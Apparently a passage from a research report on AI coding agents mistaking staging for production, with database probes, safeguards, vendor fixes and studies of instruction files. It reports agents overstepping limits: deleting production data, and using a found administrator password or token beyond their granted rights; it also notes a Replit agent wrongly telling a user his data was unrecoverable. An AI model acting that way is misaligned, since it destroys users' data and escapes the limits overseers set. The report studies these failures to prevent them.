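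*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of agents under a particular law. It gave seven models 600 harmless-sounding requests at fictional organisations in the EU and checked whether their tool calls complied with EU law. In one task, an agent at a car insurer had to summarise a dashcam video and its relevant sounds. The agent was allowed to detect the horn or the collision, but detecting voices counted as a violation. The models acted lawfully in 38% to 55% of the scored attempts.

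These rates probably overstate how often the agents would break the law at work. The car insurer's instructions encouraged the agent to be comprehensive and told it not to ask for permission. Lichkovski and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring also ignored some legal justifications.

The insurer's instructions said that it operated in the EU, so a wrong default assumption about jurisdiction is unlikely to explain these violations. Missing knowledge doesn't seem to be the main reason either, because Gemini 2.5 Flash's results barely changed when the researchers added the relevant EU rules to its instructions and told it to comply. The estimates are uncertain, but they suggest that an agent can be given the right law and still not apply it to what it is about to do.

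No published study appears to have tested how agents handle the same task under different laws. A simple test could use the saleswoman's request and change only the address in the customer file. Researchers would count how often each agent recorded the call without consent, then ask the same model what the law in that city requires. An agent that recorded the Munich call but could describe section 201 correctly would have failed to apply information it had.

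## Making agents check and making environments distinguishable

An agent that decides to check which environment it is in has to choose a check that would give different results in each. Suppose an agent with a staging task sees that its working folder is named `staging`. The folder would have the same name if someone had pasted the production address into the configuration file, so the name is no evidence of where the database connection leads.

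Labels can also be misleading. On Replit, the shell of a project's workspace may contain the setting `REPLIT_ENVIRONMENT=production` even though the workspace uses the development database. Replit explains in its documentation that the setting describes the company's own platform. The workspace and the published app both read their database address from a variable named `DATABASE_URL`, so only the address in that variable differs between them.

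### Before a database migration

Suppose an agent has to run a migration, which is a change to a database's structure, to remove the `fax` column from the customer table on a PostgreSQL staging server.

An agent can start by printing the host it is connected to. In `psql`, the command `\conninfo` shows the host that the client used. But if a developer has set up a tunnel, which makes a remote server reachable under a local name, that host misleadingly appears as `localhost`. The query `SELECT inet_server_addr();` gets the address from the server itself and will often reveal the tunnel.

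The agent then compares the address with a list of approved staging servers. A person should write this list, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit it. A list of servers where the migration may run is safer than a list of production servers to avoid, because if somebody forgets to add a server, the migration won't run there. The list may still be wrong if the team has started using one of the staging servers in production.

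The time of the last write can reveal that kind of switch. If the newest order is two minutes old on a server that should be idle, the agent should stop and ask. A recent order isn't proof, since test programs can place orders too. Replit's documentation suggests a stronger test of which database a live app uses, looking for a record the user has just created in the app. If a test order from the public website appears in the agent's database, that database receives live data, whatever its label.

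These two checks work well together because they rely on different information. Suppose the list is wrong for one server in 50, and the last write fails to expose a live server one time in ten. If the errors are unrelated, both checks miss in only one case in 500. Two labels copied from the same configuration file, however, will usually be wrong together.

The agent can next do a dry run. In PostgreSQL, it can open a transaction, remove the column, look at the result and roll everything back. This shows whether the migration works, but not which server the agent is on, because the dry run would work in production too. It also locks the table while it runs. MySQL commits structural changes immediately, so rolling back there would not restore the column.

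If everything agrees, the agent can act, but it should use the connection it just checked, because a separate migration tool may read its own configuration file and connect somewhere else. The simplest solution is to put the checks at the top of the migration script and have the script stop if any of them fails.

### Operating systems, aliases and scripts

Similar probes exist for other look-alikes, and each has a blind spot:

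| Question | Probe | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Which operating system is this? | `uname -s`, on the machine where the command will run | Tools from elsewhere, such as GNU `sed` on a Mac |
| How does this version of a command behave? | Run it on a throwaway file and list the folder | Effects that depend on the real files |
| Is `rm` an alias? | `type -a rm`, in the shell that will run it | What a replacement program named `rm` does |
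| What does `clean` do? | Open the script | Other scripts it calls, and settings that choose its target |
| What would `make clean` do? | `make -n clean`, which prints the commands | Some lines run anyway, such as those that start with `+` |

Trying a command on a throwaway file is often better than identifying the system. An agent that runs its `sed` command on a one-line test file will see whether a stray backup appears, without needing to know which version of `sed` it has. This doesn't work for `killall`, because its effects can't be confined to a test file.

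Reading a script may not be enough. If `clean` contains the line `rm -rf "$TARGET"`, the agent also has to print the value of `TARGET` that the script will use.

These probes and the migration sequence are based on engineering practice. No controlled study appears to have measured how many accidents they prevent when agents use them. The closest evidence comes from Xu and colleagues' tests, where agents that read back their entries caught many mistakes, but those agents checked after acting.

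### Safeguards that don't depend on the agent's judgement

An accident like the one at PocketOS requires several things to go wrong in a row: the agent mistakes its target, it has a credential that works there, the service accepts the request, the data disappears immediately, and nobody has another copy. A safeguard at any of the later steps can prevent the accident even if the agent never doubts its first guess.

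Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, tested some of these safeguards. In 9,468 trials, they gave six small open models jobs such as tidying staging or freeing disk space on nine kinds of database. They also applied 22 typical mistakes by script, without a model. Several of the results below come from recounts they made after seeing the first tables.

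Valkey, a database that stores values under keys, has numbered compartments, and every new connection starts in compartment 0, where the researchers had put production. The command `FLUSHDB` empties the connection's current compartment without naming it. Valkey permanently lost protected data in 57 trials with its standard settings, and in 23 of those an agent emptied production when it meant to empty staging. A team can avoid this by leaving compartment 0 empty, so that a command run there by default does no harm.

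The researchers also tried a restricted login, which could change data but generally couldn't drop or empty whole tables. It prevented the loss of original data on Valkey and on Kafka, a system for passing messages between programs. It made almost no difference to that loss on PostgreSQL, MySQL and two other systems, because the login could still delete rows.

This login worked on both staging and production, so the study doesn't test separate credentials. They help when environments look alike. If the agent's password works only on staging, a mistaken connection to production produces a login error instead of going unnoticed.

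Separation helps only if the agent can't find the other password. Kaya and colleagues planted an administrator's password in a table. Qwen3.5-9B saw the password in 70 trials and used it in 20. Agents mostly used it to try to change the database's structure, which their own login didn't allow. The PocketOS agent, a much stronger model, did something similar with the token it found.

In the scripted tests, the vendors' minimum backup set-up reversed every loss of protected rows on four relational databases. Some databases also make copies by default. Cassandra takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table, and it permanently lost protected data in none of 432 trials, compared with 15% of trials on MySQL and SQLite. The MySQL figure is partly due to the test setup, because the researchers had cleared the log an administrator might have used to rebuild the data.

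A backup next to the original is much less safe, because a table named `orders_backup` looks like clutter to an agent that is tidying up. In 215 of the 392 trials with permanent losses, the only thing lost was a copy of the orders table kept in the production database. One task told agents to remove everything that wasn't on a list, and the copy wasn't on it.

Other common safeguards act when somebody requests a deletion. With deletion protection, a service refuses to delete a database until someone turns the protection off in a separate step. Delayed deletion keeps the data for a while after the service accepts the request. A confirmation that names the target makes the requester look at what they are about to delete.

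A customer's report, *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, says that Railway's dashboard makes users type a name before a destructive change. This check works best when the name means something to the person typing it. A code such as `3d2c42fb` would be easy to copy without thinking, whereas "production, last write 40 seconds ago" might make somebody stop. An agent can copy either one, so the confirmation is more useful if a person has to answer it.

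| Safeguard | Link it breaks | Remaining gap | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate credentials | The agent can get into production | Another password within reach | Engineering practice |
| Login without rights to drop tables | The database accepts the command | Deleting rows | Tested by Kaya and colleagues, with mixed results |
| Deletion protection | The service accepts the deletion | Agents with the right to turn it off | Engineering practice |
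| Confirmation that names the target | The request goes out unexamined | Agents that copy the name, people who don't read it | Engineering practice |
| Delayed deletion | The data disappears at once | Losses that nobody notices in time, emptied tables | Engineering practice |
| Backups stored elsewhere | Nobody has another copy | Changes since the last copy, backups that don't work | Restoring tested on scripted mistakes |

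Programming agents have their own approval rules. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) compares the vendors' documentation as of October 2026 and reports that OpenAI's Codex requires approval for tool calls marked as destructive, while Claude Code excludes certain critical removal commands from automatic approval. Such rules depend on recognising the danger, but the PocketOS deletion was a web request sent with `curl`, a general-purpose program that agents also use for harmless downloads.

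Kaya and colleagues tested a list of forbidden command patterns on the scripted mistakes. The list did as well as the restricted login on five of the nine types of mistake, better on three and worse on one. They had written the patterns alongside the mistakes, so the list would probably do worse against commands they hadn't thought of.

### What Railway and Replit changed

Railway had a warning eleven days before the PocketOS accident. On 13 April 2026, another customer lost a database volume after deleting it through the API. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. The API's documentation mentioned that deletion was permanent, so a careful agent could have learned this by reading it.

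Railway's *Changelog #0288* (1 May 2026) announced that the dashboard's 48-hour delay now also applied to the API and gave the deletion by an AI agent as the reason. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays the deletion of a volume's backups and will reconsider how its website presents the different kinds of token. Reconsidering the presentation seems necessary, because when sungkhum asked Railway about such fixes in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, somebody replied that scoped keys would be nice, perhaps without knowing that Railway already offered narrower tokens.

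Railway's changes take effect late in the chain of events. An agent with a broad token can still request the deletion of a production volume, but the customer now has two days to cancel the deletion. Railway also offers agents a connection that uses short-lived tokens for projects the user chooses. Abdelwahab claims that the connection's predefined set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That claim is too strong, because an agent can use a permitted tool on the wrong target.

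Replit's changes act earlier. Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025), which covers the company's blog posts, lists separate development and production databases, a system for restoring earlier versions of a project, better use of documentation by the agent, and a planned mode for discussing changes without making any. Some of these match complaints from SaaStr, the company whose data the agent had deleted. SaaStr noted in its review that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on restoring data, which may be why the agent told Lemkin he couldn't get his data back.

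Today the agent can't modify the production database, according to Replit's documentation. It can usually read a copy that lags slightly behind. Structural changes reach production when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user try them on a migrated copy, and applies them after the user approves. A user who renames a column and doesn't confirm the rename still loses the column's data.

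Replit also keeps a removed production database for seven days. As at Railway, this doesn't cover rows deleted from a database that still exists. Recovering those rows requires a different process.

In older Replit projects, a copied app could look private but still share the original's database. When a user copied an app under the old system, the copy inherited the original's `DATABASE_URL`, so somebody experimenting in the copy could change the original's live data. Replit shut these shared databases down on 8 June 2026, almost a year after Lemkin's accident.

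Replit's restriction would prevent more accidents than a delay, as long as the agent has no other route to production. But it also stops the agent from repairing live data when the user wants it to. Neither company's account includes accident rates before and after the changes, so their effect is unknown.

### Written local knowledge

Site-specific conventions are hard for an agent to check because it doesn't know which ones to look for. An obvious remedy is to write them down, and many software projects do this in an instruction file, usually `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which programming agents load at the start of each session.

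Evaluations from 2026 disagree about whether context files such as AGENTS.md help with ordinary programming tasks. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) reports that the files made agents faster. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four models and found higher costs and no significant change in success. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) analysed 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex and found no measurable effect on correctness.

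| Study | Comparison | Tasks solved | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* | File or no file | – | Median time down 28.6%, median output down 16.6% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Developers' file or no file | Up 2.4%, not significant | Cost up by at most 19% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Model-written file or no file | Down 0.5% and 2% on two sets, not significant | Cost up 20% and 23% |
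| Khatri, Claude Code | Full file or no file | 55.6% or 53.3% | No clear overall change |
| Khatri, Codex | Full file or no file | 56.9% or 58.8% | No clear change |

Khatri's study had only 17 tasks and could easily have missed a moderate effect. He suggests that the studies disagree partly because a task that is borderline for one agent may be trivial or hopeless for another, in which case the file can't change the result.

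For look-alike environments, it matters more whether agents use the local facts in the file than how often they succeed, because most of these tasks probably contained no trap. Agents mostly do use these facts. In Gloaguen and colleagues' tests, agents used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Projects that mention `uv` are presumably the ones that need it, which may explain some of the difference.

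One of Khatri's projects came closer to a look-alike, because its tests took over 20 minutes, which an agent would not expect from a typical project. Its file warned about this. Without the file, Claude Code ran the complete tests an average of 3.67 times per attempt. With the file in its instructions, it ran them 2.44 times, and the average attempt took about 23% less time. These results cover only a handful of tasks, and Khatri treats them as exploratory.

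Following the file closely becomes a problem when the file is out of date. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied three real projects whose files still pointed to folders that had moved. Over 732 runs, they gave two Claude models 22 bugs to fix, with the outdated line, a corrected line or no line in the file. Agents used an outdated test command in 78 of 80 runs and an outdated procedure for adding a component in 55 of 80. They never used an outdated code location, because none of the tasks required that file.

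The agents fixed nearly every bug anyway. Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed about two more tool calls with the outdated test command than with the corrected one. No agent repaired an instruction file or suggested that the user do so, so the next agent would read the same faulty line.

In these cases the missing folder was a sign to the agents that something was wrong. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, studied a less obvious conflict. They built 40 small projects in which the instruction file specified one convention, such as printing messages, while all the existing code used another, such as writing them to a log. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway.

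Xu and Wu then added a sentence to the user's instructions telling the agent to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the documentation. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. But the documentation was always the outdated source in this experiment. If a team had just adopted a new convention and hadn't yet updated its code, the same sentence would presumably make the agent follow the old convention.

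It also can't help when there is no code to compare with the file. If `AGENTS.md` still lists db2 as the staging server after db2 has gone live, the code may well contain nothing that contradicts it. A team can reduce this risk by recording the check instead of the answer, for example "run `whichdb` before any migration". That instruction can become outdated too, but running a missing command usually produces an error.

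Even a correct instruction file may not be enough. In the forum post *The Replit Agent can't remember the database architecture*, a user's agent gave wrong advice about which database the app used, although the project's instruction file described the setup in detail. A line in the startup log showing the actual connection exposed the mistake.

### Statements of scope

Prompts often describe the environment, for example "you are on staging". A true description takes little effort to write and usually works, but a false one can do more harm than leaving it out, as Anthropic's prompts about a simulation without internet access did. Xu and Wu suggest a reason that may apply here too. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output, which protects them from malicious text in files and web pages. A model trained this way would also rank a false description in the prompt above tool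 output that contradicts it.

An instruction that limits what an agent may change is safer than one that describes its environment. "Change only servers on this list, and stop if you are connected to any other" remains correct when the agent is connected to the wrong server, whereas "you are on staging" becomes false. No study appears to have compared the two wordings. The limit works only if the agent checks its connection and obeys, so it can't replace separate credentials.

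### What checking costs

Extra checks are worthwhile only when the expected loss outweighs the burden they add, and some safeguards require more than a few extra commands. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) follows Claude Code, mostly running a DeepSeek model, through eight database incidents in a live messaging system. The agent could write queries for the production database, but a person had to run each one. By the time the results came back, the lock causing the trouble might have disappeared.

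The agent's first diagnosis was wrong in all five incidents that depended on processes running at the same time, and lack of access to production contributed to each error. Several of these diagnoses led to fixes that the team had to deploy and then correct. Pinto directed the agent himself and didn't compare it with one that had full access, so the report can't show how much faster full access would have been. It does suggest that keeping an agent out of production can lead it to guess what is happening there. A read-only copy like Replit's partly resolves the conflict between protecting production and letting the agent check it, since it lets the agent look without changing anything.

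Reading approval requests takes attention, and a person may stop reading them if only one in a thousand is dangerous. No measurements of this effect with programming agents seem to be available, but people do turn approvals off. In Pinto's study, the agent ran in a mode that bypassed permission prompts, although a second developer had to approve every code change. Asking only about actions that are hard to undo would leave fewer requests to read.

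A safeguard can also create a new look-alike. After Railway introduced its delay, meirelon reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that deletions succeeded but the volumes remained. Railway explained that the volumes were still visible because they were in the 48-hour window. meirelon had assumed the deletions had failed and kept repeating them. An agent might do the same, or look for a more forceful command.

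Checks that wrongly indicate success may be the most harmful, because the agent then stops looking for a problem. In Mehtiyev and colleagues' runs, the outdated test command found no tests and returned an error. But the agents had passed its output through another program to shorten it, and that program finished normally, so the shell reported success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, the first check of the fix ran no tests.

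The output did include a message that no tests had run, so an agent that read it could have noticed. A safer design treats an empty result as a failure, such as by requiring a minimum number of tests. Maintainers can also try a check on a case that should fail. For example, a team that relies on the migration script could point it at a disposable server that isn't on the approved list and see whether it stops.
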